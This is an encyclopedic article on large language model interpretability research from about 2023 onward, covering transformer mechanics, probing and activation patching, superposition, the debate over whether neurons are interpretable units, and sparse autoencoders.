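# Research agendas in large language model interpretability around 2023

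## The inside of a language model, and who was studying it in 2023

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and computes a probability for every candidate for the next piece of text. Its developers choose an architecture and a training method, and training then sets billions of numbers called weights. Nobody writes the procedure the model uses to turn a question into an answer, and it can't simply be read from the weights. Around 2023, a small number of companies, non-profits and university groups were trying to recover that procedure, or useful parts of it, by examining models' internals.

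In the 2023 talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compared a trained network to a compiled program that never had source code. The weights, which stay fixed after training, correspond to the compiled program. The activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes a particular input, correspond to the program's state as it runs.

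Some people doubted that the job was feasible. Olah guessed that an interesting network would be harder to reverse-engineer than the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system, and told the audience about a long-time colleague who considered all interpretability research worthless. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, answers such doubts in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* by pointing out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems designed by humans, which ought to make them easier to study than living things. A researcher can record any activation, change it and run the same prompt again, which a neuroscientist can't do with a brain.

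### One prompt through a transformer

Almost all of these models are transformers. Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", a competent model continues with "Rome". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Different models split text differently, and one version of Meta's Llama splits "Colosseum" alone into four tokens, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens*, which presents a browser tool for teaching interpretability to beginners.

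The model then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. This vector is the starting state of the *residual stream* at that token's position. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and layers exchange information only through it. Its width ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the state after layer ℓ as a sum:

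$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k \right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's initial vector, and $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ are the outputs of the two halves of layer $k$. The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Because the state is a sum, researchers can estimate how much any single component contributed to the answer "Rome". This would be much harder if each layer replaced the previous layer's output.

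The attention half of a layer consists of several *attention heads* working in parallel, and they are the only parts of the model that move information between positions. The Colosseum prompt shows why the model needs them. The prediction comes from the stream at the last token, "of", and nothing in that word's own vector has to do with Italy. A head computes a "query" from the stream at "of" and a "key" from the stream at each position up to and including "of"; the better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets. The head's output at position $i$ is

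$$W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$, $A_{ij}$ is the weight on that position, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies. Elhage and colleagues stressed that the two parts are separable: $A$ settles where the information comes from, and the product $W_O W_V$ settles what arrives. A researcher can therefore study each alone.

The other half of the layer, the feed-forward or MLP block, processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by another matrix to produce the update. The numbers in the middle are the *neurons*, and a block typically has four times as many of them as the stream has dimensions. Barez and colleagues describe a rough division in which attention routes information and MLP blocks transform it and often retrieve facts.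 In 2021 researchers understood the MLP half least. Elhage and colleagues left it out of most of the small models they analysed and reported much less success with it. This was a large omission, since MLP layers hold about two thirds of a language model's parameters. One obstacle to understanding them is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because a network represents more properties than it has dimensions (the superposition hypothesis).

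After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix turns the stream into one score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives probabilities, so the difference between two logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. If the logit of "Rome" exceeds that of "Paris" by 2.3, the model gives "Rome" about ten times the probability of "Paris". To produce a longer answer, the software appends the chosen token to the prompt and runs the model again.

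### Probes, ablations and patches

To find where in the model the landmark's location is represented, a researcher can collect activations from many sentences about landmarks, label each sentence "France" or "Italy", and train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the label from the activations. If the probe does well on sentences that were not in its training data, the activations contain information about the country.

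A probe's success shows a correlation, which leaves open whether the model uses the information when it answers. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, also warn that a probe's score can reflect the learning capacity of the probe more than the contents of the model. Some early probing methods appeared to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones. Simpler probes and proper baselines reduce this risk, but the evidence is still correlational.

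In *ablation*, the researcher intervenes by overwriting an activation with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, and checks whether the answer gets worse. But an activation may carry many kinds of information at once. For the Colosseum prompt, it may encode that the text is in English, that it states a fact about a place, and that it concerns a particular landmark. Losing any of these could spoil the answer, so a drop in performance is weak evidence of which one mattered. Zeros can also put the network into a state it never reaches in normal use.

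*Activation patching* is more selective, because it replaces the activation with one from a second, closely matched prompt. It takes three runs:

1. Run a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, which the model completes with "Paris", and save the activations.
2. Run the Colosseum prompt and note that the answer is "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run.

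In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, copying the layer 20 residual stream at the token "Tower" is enough to change the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". The last two runs used the same weights and prompt and differed only in the patched activation, so the patch caused the change. Researchers often use a finer measure of the effect than whether the top answer changes. One such measure, used in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome".

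An activation patching experiment compares two prompts, and it can find only the parts of the model that handle the differences between them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give three examples based on the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Comparing it with a sentence about the Louvre isolates the parts that handle the landmark, and comparing it with an Italian translation isolates the parts that handle the language. Comparing prompts that end in "the city of" and "the country of" isolates the parts that select which fact to recall.

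The direction of the patch also matters. Copying a Colosseum activation into the Eiffel Tower run tests whether it is *sufficient* to bring back "Rome". Copying an Eiffel Tower activation into the Colosseum run tests whether the original activation was *necessary* for "Rome". The two tests can give different results. If the answer requires two components together, restoring either one alone has no effect, but breaking either one does damage. If each component could do the job alone, restoring one is enough and breaking one has little effect. Real models contain this second kind of redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" heads that take over when another head fails, and cite a case in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss. A small effect from one patch is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant. Even a large effect shows only that the activation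 mattered on those prompts, not how the model computed it.

Papers from the period use several other names for the method, including "causal tracing", "interchange intervention" and "resample ablation", sometimes with slight differences in procedure.

### Who was asking what

By late 2022 five organisations had teams on this kind of research: Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind, the non-profit Redwood Research, and the London start-up Conjecture. Their researchers talked to one another, mainly about superposition, but disagreed about how central it was and how solvable. They also disagreed about how untidy the inside of a network would prove to be, though most expected something between clean, separable mechanisms and a dense mass of correlations. Those who expected the dense mass had less reason to trace individual mechanisms and more reason to build causal models at a higher level of abstraction.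 The field also had no transformer that everyone had agreed to study in depth, as biologists study the fruit fly.

In December 2022, Neel Nanda, a co-author of the 2021 Anthropic paper who later worked at Google DeepMind, published a more detailed inventory. *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* was a series of posts for newcomers. Nanda graded each problem from A (a few days to two weeks for a beginner) to D (an ambitious idea that still needed scoping). The problems fell into nine areas: language models of one to four layers, larger language models, networks trained on arithmetic and similar tasks, superposition, training dynamics, techniques and tools, image models, reinforcement learning, and the neurons of MLP layers. Some of the problems were very basic. Nanda knew of nobody who had reverse-engineered the weights of even one interpretable neuron in a one-layer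 language model. Another problem was to explain why a small network learning to add five-digit numbers improves in a separate jump for each digit.

In July 2024 Nanda added a note that the list was no longer a reliable guide to problems worth working on, because it did not cover sparse autoencoders. This method for extracting features from activations had spread since the list was published.

More groups were active by the end of 2023. The table lists the main question associated with each, although most worked on several.

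| Group | Main question |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | How can one separate features that share the same neurons? |
| OpenAI | Can one language model explain the neurons of another? |
| Google DeepMind | Do methods that work on small models carry over to very large ones? |
| Redwood Research | How can one test whether a proposed mechanism is the real one? |
| Conjecture | What should replace the neuron as the unit of analysis? |
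| Apollo Research | Could inspecting a model's internals expose deception? |
| EleutherAI | How do predictions form across layers, and abilities across training? |
| Center for AI Safety | Can one locate and adjust a concept such as honesty? |
| Timaeus | When in training does new internal structure appear? |
| David Bau (Northeastern) | Where does a model store a fact, and can one edit it there? |
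| Mor Geva (Tel Aviv) | How do MLP layers store and retrieve knowledge? |
| Atticus Geiger and Christopher Potts (Stanford) | Does a network's computation match a given causal model? |
| Max Tegmark (MIT) | Is there a direction in activation space for truth? |
| Martin Wattenberg (Harvard) | Does a network trained on game moves represent the board? |
| Jacob Steinhardt (Berkeley) | Can one extract what a model knows without labelled answers? |

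Bereska and Gavves distinguish "bottom-up" work, which starts from neurons, weights and connections, from "top-down" work, which starts from a high-level concept and looks for its representation. Anthropic's research was mainly bottom-up, while the Center for AI Safety's was mainly top-down. Researchers still collaborated across groups, and by January 2025 researchers from Anthropic, Apollo, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind, Harvard, MIT, Northeastern, Tel Aviv and Timaeus had written a joint agenda, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues' *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

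### The dispute over the word "mechanistic"

Many of these groups called their work "mechanistic interpretability" but did not agree on what "mechanistic" meant. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four meanings. The strictest covers only research that identifies causal mechanisms between a network's input and its output. A looser technical meaning covers any study of a model's internals. The other two meanings are social, and refer either to the work of one particular community or to interpretability research in general.

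Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, while studying image classifiers at OpenAI. Researchers mostly explained such classifiers with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a decision, but they had begun to doubt this method. The word "mechanistic" distinguished the new work, which aimed to explain what the network does with the pixels. In 2021, after this work had moved to language models, Elhage and colleagues first defined the term explicitly, as an attempt to reverse-engineer a transformer's detailed computations, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code.

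But the contrast with saliency maps meant much less in language processing, where researchers had been probing networks for grammatical structure since about 2016. They had gone on to study attention patterns and individual neurons, sometimes with causal interventions. They had a popular workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018, and their own track at the field's main conference from 2020. The newcomers often came from outside the discipline, many of them drawn by worries about catastrophic risks from AI. Until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums, and many researchers in the older tradition did not know they existed. Some of the newcomers argued against formal publication because they feared it would speed up AI development.

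When the two groups met, the older one complained that its work was being reinvented. Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion, an organiser of BlackboxNLP, welcomed work on representations by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others in 2023, but objected that it ignored about five years of research on the same topics. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports the same complaint about rediscovered methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Nanda's 2022 guide to the field classified work inconsistently. It counted activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to a paper on editing facts, but counted that paper as non-mechanistic. Two other teams, one of them Geiger's, had already applied the technique to neural networks in 2020.

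The complaint about credit seems fair, but the label is still meaningful because its strict sense distinguishes the evidence from a probe from the evidence from a patch. How strict the definition should be is harder to settle. Some researchers would require a complete causal path from input to output, which would exclude most of the early work that made the term famous. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that the community still shares no formal definition of a mechanistic description, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) calls for philosophers to help clarify the field's concepts.

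Barez and colleagues, including Saphra and Geva, require a mechanistic analysis to engage with a model's internals and to support causal claims through intervention. A probe meets the second requirement only once someone uses the direction it has found to change the model's behaviour. Everyday usage in 2026 is looser, covering almost any work that looks at weights or activations. Researchers who still mean the full reverse-engineering of a network now tend to say "ambitious" interpretability.

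## Features and superposition: the basic units of representation

To explain a network piece by piece, researchers have to decide what the pieces are. Neurons are one candidate, since the architecture already separates them and some neurons in image classifiers have clear functions, such as detecting curves. Others respond to unrelated things. A well-known neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 classifier, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In language models, neurons with a clear meaning seemed rare. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) proposed that the basic units are instead *features*, and that a network can represent more features than it has neurons.

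"Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) does not settle on a definition of a feature. Counting any function of the input as a feature would be too broad, because "cat" and "car" seem to be features in a way that "cat plus car" does not. Requiring that people understand the property would be too strict, because a model that predicts how proteins fold may represent chemical structure that no chemist has named. The paper's working definition, which it describes as slightly circular, is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. This definition is also hard to apply to a network nobody has trained. In practice, most experiments deal with features that people can name, if only because researchers need labelled examples.

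### Directions, neurons and superposition

The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. If the features are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, the activation vector is

$$h = \sum_i x_i W_i$$

where $W_i$ is the direction for feature $i$. The standard illustration comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies close to "queen". A feature may be a very complicated function of the text. The hypothesis concerns only the format in which the network stores it. Elhage and colleagues had a reason to expect this format. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the activations that feed into it, so it can pick out a direction in one step, while other formats would generally take several layers to decode.

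People often conflate this claim with two others: that neurons are polysemantic, and that superposition makes them so. But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, even in a layer with only two neurons. Suppose feature A raises both neurons' activations equally, while feature B raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. Each neuron responds to both features, but the features' directions are at right angles, so neither interferes with the other. There is no superposition because the layer has as many dimensions as features. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this case and two others: features stored in a nonlinear format, and compositional representations that don't break down into features.

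The right method depends on the cause. In the two-neuron layer, rotating the axes would give each feature its own axis. Under superposition, no rotation can do this because there are more features than axes, so a researcher needs to find more directions than there are dimensions. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to learn these directions.

Whether features are likely to line up with individual axes also depends on the part of the network. One could rotate the residual stream and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate without changing the model's behavior, so there is no reason to expect the stream's individual axes to mean anything. An MLP block applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives it what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis. This somewhat encourages features to line up with neurons during training, though they may not. Superposition can occur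 in both the residual stream and MLP blocks.

### Composition and superposition

Neuroscientists had studied "distributed" codes, which spread information over many neurons, long before anyone looked for superposition in language models. Olah (2023) argued in *Distributed Representations* that the term covers two competing strategies, and explained them with an example from a 1989 paper by Simon Thorpe. In the example, neurons that are either on or off have to represent coloured shapes, with four possible colours and four possible shapes.

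- With one neuron for each combination, the code needs sixteen neurons.
- With one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, it needs eight. A green square switches on "green" and "square". This is *composition*.
- If the code numbers the sixteen combinations in binary, it needs only four neurons, each of which is on for eight unrelated combinations. This is superposition at its most extreme.

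The binary code can represent only one object at a time. If a red circle is 0101 and a blue square is 0011, switching on both gives 0111, which is the code for a different object. A later neuron also can't, in general, use a weighted sum to detect "anything green". The compositional code makes this easy, and a researcher can understand the code by learning what its eight neurons mean, however many combinations they can form.

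The two strategies compete because a set of $m$ on/off neurons has only $2^m$ states. If features can occur in any combination, $m$ neurons can represent only $m$ of them. If no two features occur together, each needs only one state, and the same neurons can represent about $2^m$. Real features fall between these extremes. Most combinations are rare, and the states they leave unused can represent extra features. A code can therefore mix the strategies, for example by representing "green" as neurons A and B together and "square" as D and E together.

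Olah's example also shows that a probe can detect a property that is not a basic unit of the representation. A probe for "red" would work perfectly on the sixteen-neuron code by adding up the four neurons for red shapes.

### The toy model

Toy Models of Superposition tested whether training would produce superposition in a network small enough to understand completely. The input is a list of $n$ numbers, each standing for one feature. Each is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers by multiplying it by a matrix $W$, whose columns are the feature directions. It then tries to recover the list with the same matrix transposed, a bias $b$, and a ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

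$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$$

Training minimises the squared error, with a weight $I_i$ for the importance of each feature:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Without the ReLU, the best such network keeps the $m$ most important features and drops the rest. Any extra feature would have to overlap with the others, and the resulting errors, called *interference*, would always increase the loss by more than representing the feature reduces it. The ReLU changes this tradeoff because it removes negative interference without adding error, and a negative bias can push small positive interference below zero so that the ReLU removes it too.

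For example, a network can store two features in one dimension as the single number $x_1 - x_2$. The number is positive if only feature 1 is active and negative if only feature 2 is active, so two ReLUs can tell these cases apart. If both features are active, they partly or wholly cancel. When Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity and relative importance of the two features, the best solution switched abruptly between dropping a feature and storing both, which they compared to a phase change in physics.

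When the network had two dimensions for five features of varying importance, the number it represented again depended on sparsity. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the others. At 80% sparsity it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

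### The pentagon, worked through

Take a regular pentagon and number the features 1 to 5 around it, so that neighbours are 72 degrees apart and the others 144 degrees apart. Let $r^2$ be the squared length of each direction. Suppose that feature 1 is active with value 1 and the rest are zero. To recover this exactly, its own output must be 1 and its neighbours' outputs must not rise above zero:

$$r^2 + b = 1, \qquad r^2 \cos 72^\circ + b = 0$$

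Since $\cos 72^\circ$ is about 0.309, the solution is $r^2 = 1.447$ and $b = -0.447$. The two features on the far side receive $1.447 \times (-0.809) - 0.447$, which is negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero too. Two dimensions can therefore store five features without error, as long as only one is active at a time. The table shows what happens when two are active.

| Active features (value 1) | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
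|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.447 | 1.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (144° apart) | 0 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, each active feature receives $1.447 - 1.171 - 0.447 = -0.171$, so both outputs are zero. Feature 2, which lies between them, receives 0.447 from each, and the bias subtracts 0.447, leaving an output of 0.447. The network's output therefore includes a feature that was absent and omits the two that were present. If all five features are active, their directions cancel and every output is zero.

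Sparsity determines how often this happens. If each feature is active 5% of the time, two or more are active together on about 2% of inputs. If each is active half the time, that rises to 81%, and the network would do better to represent only two features properly.

Recovery in this example is exact only for a value of 1. A lone feature with value 0.5 comes out as 0.28, and any value below 0.31 comes out as 0. The networks in the paper, which had to handle values from 0 to 1, used a smaller negative bias.

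The table also shows a total squared error of 0.4 for the neighbours and 2.2 for the pair further apart, so placing features that often occur together side by side reduces the error. Elhage and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Their networks placed correlated features at right angles where there was room and close together where there wasn't, and tended to place features that never occurred together opposite each other. Most later studies nevertheless used uncorrelated features. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) criticise this simplification as the reason researchers usually treat interference only as noise for the network to minimise and filter out.

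In larger toy networks, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the features formed pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. "Toy Models of Superposition" acknowledged that these shapes might be peculiar to the toy model. The more important result was that a small network could also *compute* in superposition, taking the absolute values of sparse inputs in a hidden layer whose neurons they shared. Storing overlapping features in the residual stream and computing with them in MLP neurons are separate abilities, and the disputes of 2026 are about whether real models do both.

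### What turned up in real models

The toy networks showed that superposition can happen. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for it in seven language models from EleutherAI's Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained probes to detect more than 100 features, letting each probe read only $k$ neurons. If a probe succeeds with $k = 1$, one neuron tracks the feature, but if it needs several, the feature may be in superposition.

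Their clearest example was the phrase "social security", which the model receives as two tokens. In one early layer, they found three neurons that fired for the phrase but mostly did not fire when only one of its words was present. Each neuron also fired for many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. But these unrelated phrases differed from neuron to neuron, and the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data. Two-word phrases suit superposition well because only one can end at any given token, so the model never has to represent two of them at the same token.

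These neurons are easy to mislabel. One in the smallest model fired on "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other phrases, but when the team ran the model over 10 billion tokens, 16 of the neuron's 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning "Schönhe". Anyone who looked only at those 20 activations would have concluded that the neuron detected one German word.

Neurons in the middle layers appeared more specialized. One responded to French text, and another fired on the word "return" only in Go code. Setting a French neuron to zero raised the 70-million-parameter model's loss on French text by 8% and hardly changed its loss on other text. In the largest model, doing the same raised the loss on French by only 0.2%.

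Gurnee and colleagues were careful about how much this proved. A probe that needs three neurons may be detecting a combination of features. For example, a model could represent a living female footballer with separate neurons for "living", "female" and "plays football", each responding to only that feature. A neuron that seems to respond to a single feature may also respond to others that are too rare to show up in a sample. One neuron scored above 0.95 (out of 1) as a detector of the titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest were on section headings. The phrase neurons are therefore good evidence of superposition in early layers, but much weaker evidence about the network as a whole.

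### Polytopes and circles

Some researchers doubted that directions were the right unit. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), from Conjecture, proposed describing networks in terms of regions of activation space instead. A network built from ReLUs computes a different linear function depending on which of its neurons are on. The points at which neurons switch on or off divide activation space into flat-sided regions, called polytopes, and the network is exactly linear within each one.

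The pentagon has such boundaries. A lone feature with value 0.3 and the same feature with value 0.4 lie in the same direction, but only the larger one produces any output. So direction alone doesn't determine what the network will do, as the polytope view correctly holds. But a large network has an enormous number of polytopes, so researchers have to group them to describe them, and directions remained the more popular way of summarising what they have in common.

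*Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), by Joshua Engels, Max Tegmark and others at MIT, later made a smaller correction to the linear picture. It reported that language models place the days of the week around a circle, and likewise the months. A circle takes two dimensions, and neither means much without the other. When the team changed a model's position on the circle, its answers to questions such as which day falls two days after Monday changed accordingly. These features still add to others in the same activation vector, so most of the linear picture holds if a feature can occupy a plane instead of a line.

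### The 2026 case for neurons

After 2023, many researchers stopped studying neurons directly and worked with learned lists of features instead. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata had co-written the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous.

The argument starts with that neuron, which Cammarata now describes as a detector of V shapes. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes suppress it, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. The shared shape makes grouping cats with cars less arbitrary, though a later layer still can't distinguish the two from this neuron alone.

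The same 2020 paper had introduced superposition with a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination back out, so the car feature wasn't stored there, and knows of no published circuit where a feature spread across neurons is recovered later. Requiring that later neurons read the feature back out is a demanding but reasonable standard. The "social security" neurons don't clearly meet it either, because a probe found their sum without showing whether later layers use it.

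Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the deep layers of InceptionV1. Cammarata retrained the network with the same size and training data, but added architectural improvements that others had introduced to help deep layers learn. In the retrained network, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable, though smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for different kinds of car.

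This is the strongest part of the case, because under superposition a network short of neurons should instead pack unrelated features together. It may also help explain some evidence on the other side. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the main directions of variation across neurons gave more complete explanations than single neurons did, and that people found them easier to interpret. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, and its neurons may be messy for similar reasons.

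To explain the mixtures that remain, Cammarata proposes *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron develops related offshoots during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". According to a passage quoted in *I Can See Everything* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, another neuron fired on "pr", on strings of encoded web addresses and on some Bengali. The decoded addresses contained "pr" words. Such cases are convincing individually, but a patient observer can find a connection between almost any two things, so the argument needs measurements that don't depend on the observer's ingenuity.

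The main measurement comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. Neurons in such models can take large positive or large negative values, and Cammarata counts the two sides, or *poles*, separately. About 90% of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on how weak an activation must be before it is ignored and on what counts as one thing.

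These figures are also hard to compare with older ones. Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI, which used a language model to explain neurons, found about 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable by its most generous measure. Mowshowitz points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. A fairer comparison uses the same network. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports Cammarata's new estimate that about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons have one main meaning. The weights had not changed since 2023, so the whole increase must come from better tools and a different standard, though how much each contributed is unclear.

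### Testing whether neurons are usable units

The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata), appeared in November 2026. It tests three ways neurons might fail as units of explanation, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that activates only some of its MLP parameters for each token.

A short description could not cover a neuron's effect if that effect were spread across its whole range of activations. To test whether it was, the team set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the expert layers to zero each time the model ran. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%, which suggests that a description can focus mostly on strong activations, although a small average increase in loss can include greater damage on particular tasks.

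The team also checked whether neurons might play too many roles to list. It traced which earlier components drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, then grouped the neuron's firings into *modes* by their role in the computation. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Exceptions included a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes, and the team accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

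The remaining concern was that a neuron's description might sound right without predicting when the neuron fires. AI agents experimented on each neuron and wrote a description, which a second model used to judge whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The second model was right 95% of the time when it had to distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text. In a harder test, the team removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values guessed from the description. This reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

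The 73% figure is more informative than the 95% figure because random text is an easy comparison, as the neuron for paper titles showed in 2023. If a description produces false alarms on 5% of passages and the neuron fires on one passage in a thousand, there are about fifty false alarms for every real firing.

Researchers outside Goodfire had been moving in the same direction. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) judged neurons by what they add to the output as well as by what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 adds "John" both when the prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper,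 a password-cracking program, so its output is consistent even though its inputs have little in common. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

### Where superposition may remain

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the 2023 study of Pythia, called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. Nanda thought that the essay defined a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic. The modes in the companion paper partly address this, since they group firings by what the network does with them, but researchers must still judge how different two firings must be to count separately.

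A different reply is that the essay looks for superposition in the wrong place. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* describes work in which Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore of MIT examined the output layers of models with up to about 70 billion parameters. These layers have to represent tens of thousands of tokens in a few thousand dimensions. Every token had a direction, even the rare ones, which the models could have dropped to represent the common ones cleanly. The directions overlapped, and the overlap was inversely proportional to the model's width, as the theory of superposition predicts. This is direct evidence of overlapping directions in the space where the residual stream ends, but it is not evidence about whether MLP neurons are polysemantic.

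Linda Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, also expects something like superposition in the residual stream but none in the neurons. One reason is that interference everywhere would create too much noise. The other is that the stream needs compression far more than the neurons do. In a model with 32 layers, each with four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, 128 neurons write to the stream per dimension. Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, their outputs would have to overlap there. Overlap also produces spurious connections between features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, regard these connections as a central obstacle to describing a model's circuits in general, rather than only on single prompts.

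On this view, Cammarata could be right about most neurons, and superposition would still be a problem for anyone who studies the residual stream. The early-layer phrase neurons are harder to fit into this view because they sit in MLP blocks and looked like superposition in 2023. Tracing how later layers use their outputs would help settle whether they are in superposition.

Even a full list of neuron meanings would leave some of the network unexplained. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda worries that no one could guarantee that the list was complete, and that neurons may do something together that their separate descriptions don't suggest. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a dangerous plan only when it fires together with one for socks.

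## Sparse autoencoders: extracting features from activations

To extract features from superposition, researchers needed a method that could find more directions than the activation space has dimensions. *Dictionary learning*, which neuroscientists had used since the 1990s, looked suitable. It assumes that every activation vector is roughly a sum of a few directions from a long list, the dictionary, and it learns the list from a large sample of activations. Unlike probing, it doesn't require researchers to choose which features to look for beforehand.

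Anthropic also tried to avoid the problem by training models in which very few neurons fire at once. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons remained polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains why with a model that has one on/off neuron and is given four equally common contexts, each with its own next token. If the neuron fires only in the first context, the model predicts that token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in the first two contexts, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, and the team turned to extracting features from ordinary models.

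### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Finding the sparsest possible sum for each vector is computationally very hard. A *sparse autoencoder* approximates it with a small network that has a single, usually very wide, hidden layer. Given an activation vector $x$, it computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e (x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

The first formula is the encoder. For each dictionary entry it produces a number, zero or above, that measures how strongly that feature is present. The decoder multiplies each of these numbers by the feature's direction, a column of $W_d$, and adds up the results to get $\hat{x}$, a reconstruction of $x$. The vectors $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned offsets. Training minimises the average of

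$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the active features, and $\lambda$ sets how much error to accept in exchange for sparser features. The directions all have length 1 because otherwise training could halve every $f_i$ and double every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the output.

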